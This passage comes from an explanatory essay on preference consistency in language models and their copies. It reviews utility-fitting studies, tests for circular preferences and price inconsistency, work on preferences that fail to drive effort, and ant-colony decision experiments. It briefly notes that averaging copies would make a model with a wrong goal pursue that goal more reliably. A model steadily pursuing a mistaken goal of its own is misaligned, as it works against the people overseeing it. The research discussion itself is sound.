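| Nine copies, independent errors | 0.04 | 0.013 | 0.053 | 0.25 |
| Nine copies, correlation of 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.067 | 0.107 | 0.63 |

With a correlation of 0.5, nine copies reduce the variance less than two independent ones would, and even a million copies could not bring it below 0.06.

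Copies of one model can easily have correlated errors. Suppose the model gives its low answer of 0.2 whenever it has read a misleading report. The mistakes mostly average out if each copy reads a different report, but if all nine read the same one, their average is no better than a single answer. Hägele and colleagues cite research finding that larger models tend to make the same errors even when they come from different companies, so using different models helps less than it might.

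Averaging also takes time, since distant copies have to exchange their answers first, and it is hard to apply to actions. Nine copies can pool their estimates of a price before trading, but they cannot average nine payments they have already made. If the bias comes from a wrong goal, averaging makes the system pursue that goal more reliably.

### Utility functions fitted to models' choices

The best-known evidence that capability brings consistency comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible states of the world, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they preferred. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model should choose x over y with probability

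P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below the number in brackets. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These utility functions predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. The largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of the groups of three outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues sampled, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce them 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

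Mazeika and colleagues sampled the choices independently, so a model could not use its earlier answers to keep them consistent. The results are therefore some evidence that copies unable to communicate would rank outcomes in a similar order. Different large models also had similar utilities, so sites running different models might disagree less than expected. But 500 outcomes form about 20.7 million groups of three, so a 1% rate of circular preferences would mean about 207,000 circles. A trader needs only one to exploit the system, provided that the outcomes can be traded. The experiment also did not give copies different information or instructions, the usual sources of conflict between offices.

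In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy a test. They took 100 of the original statements and wrote six variations of each, three weaker and three stronger. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. A model that prefers the improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A has circular preferences, like Gustafsson's professor.

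The models compared all seven versions of each statement with 30 other statements, 20 times each. For each pairing of a statement with one of the 30, a model passed if it chose every stronger version at least as often as the weaker ones. The average pass rate across 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions of one statement directly, they picked the stronger about 97% of the time, so they could evidently tell which was better.

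Size did not reliably help within the GPT-5.4 family, but letting the model reason before answering did:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning also helped two of the three other models tested with and without it, but GLM-4.5 did worse with it. This need not conflict with the results of Hägele and colleagues, because reasoning can make a model's choices more consistent overall even if its answers still vary most on the questions it reasons about longest.

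The pass rate is a strict test, since one changed answer out of 20 can be enough to fail, and the models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. A model can also pass by ignoring the differences between the seven versions, because its choice rate then never falls. This may have helped Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate (80.1%) but changed its choices little from the weakest version to the strongest. The experiment therefore shows that the fitted utility functions miss many small contradictions, but it is a less reliable way to rank models.

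Prices allow a more direct check. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines models that turn a person's description of what they want into numbers. It tests whether a single utility function measured in dollars could produce the models' average judgments, and finds that none could. If a model values a laptop at $300 more than a tablet, and a tablet at $200 more than a phone, it should value the laptop at $500 more than the phone. A model that gives a different figure contradicts itself, and such contradictions resemble the gap between the Frankfurt and Singapore prices more closely than rankings of world events do. Averaging more answers would not remove them, because they are already present in the averages.

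A consistent ranking also does not mean that a model works towards what it ranks highest. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund, and preferred the one tied to the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce.

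Urging the models to try harder produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so they could have done better. Offering to fund something generally harmful made their work worse than offering nothing. Zhou and Ackerman also cite research in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. The models' result does not prove that their preferences are empty, because a person who works equally well whatever the prize would get the same result. But it does mean that two copies with identical rankings may put no effort into a shared goal unless instructed to.

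### Ant colonies and single ants

None of these experiments compares a group with its own members on the same choice. The biologists Takao Sasaki and Stephen Pratt did so with ants in *Emergence of Group Rationality from Irrational Individuals* (2011). *Temnothorax* ants prefer dark nests with small entrances. Sasaki and Pratt offered them a darker nest and one with a smaller entrance. They then added a decoy, a third nest clearly worse than one of the two but not clearly worse than the other.

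A consistent chooser would not change its preference between two nests when offered a third that it doesn't want. Single ants changed their preference when this decoy was present, but whole colonies did not.

Sasaki and Pratt suggested that colonies avoid the mistake because few of their ants compare the nests. The colony as a whole compares them through recruitment. A scout that finds a good site recruits nestmates to it sooner than one that finds a poor site, so the better nest gains ants faster.

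The colony removed a bias that its members shared, because most of them never met the conditions that cause it. Averaging could not have done this. If nine ants all see the decoy and it sways them in the same direction, their average preference is as biased as one ant's. A team of AI agents might do something similar to the colony by having each agent rate one supplier without seeing the other suppliers. The team would also need a good way to combine the ratings. Most of Anthropic's groups lacked one when each agent held different facts about two candidates.

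In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues had ant colonies and single ants choose between two nests, and varied how much better one nest was than the other. Colonies chose the better nest more often than single ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large, because recruits to the poorer nest could bring in more recruits until the colony had committed to it.
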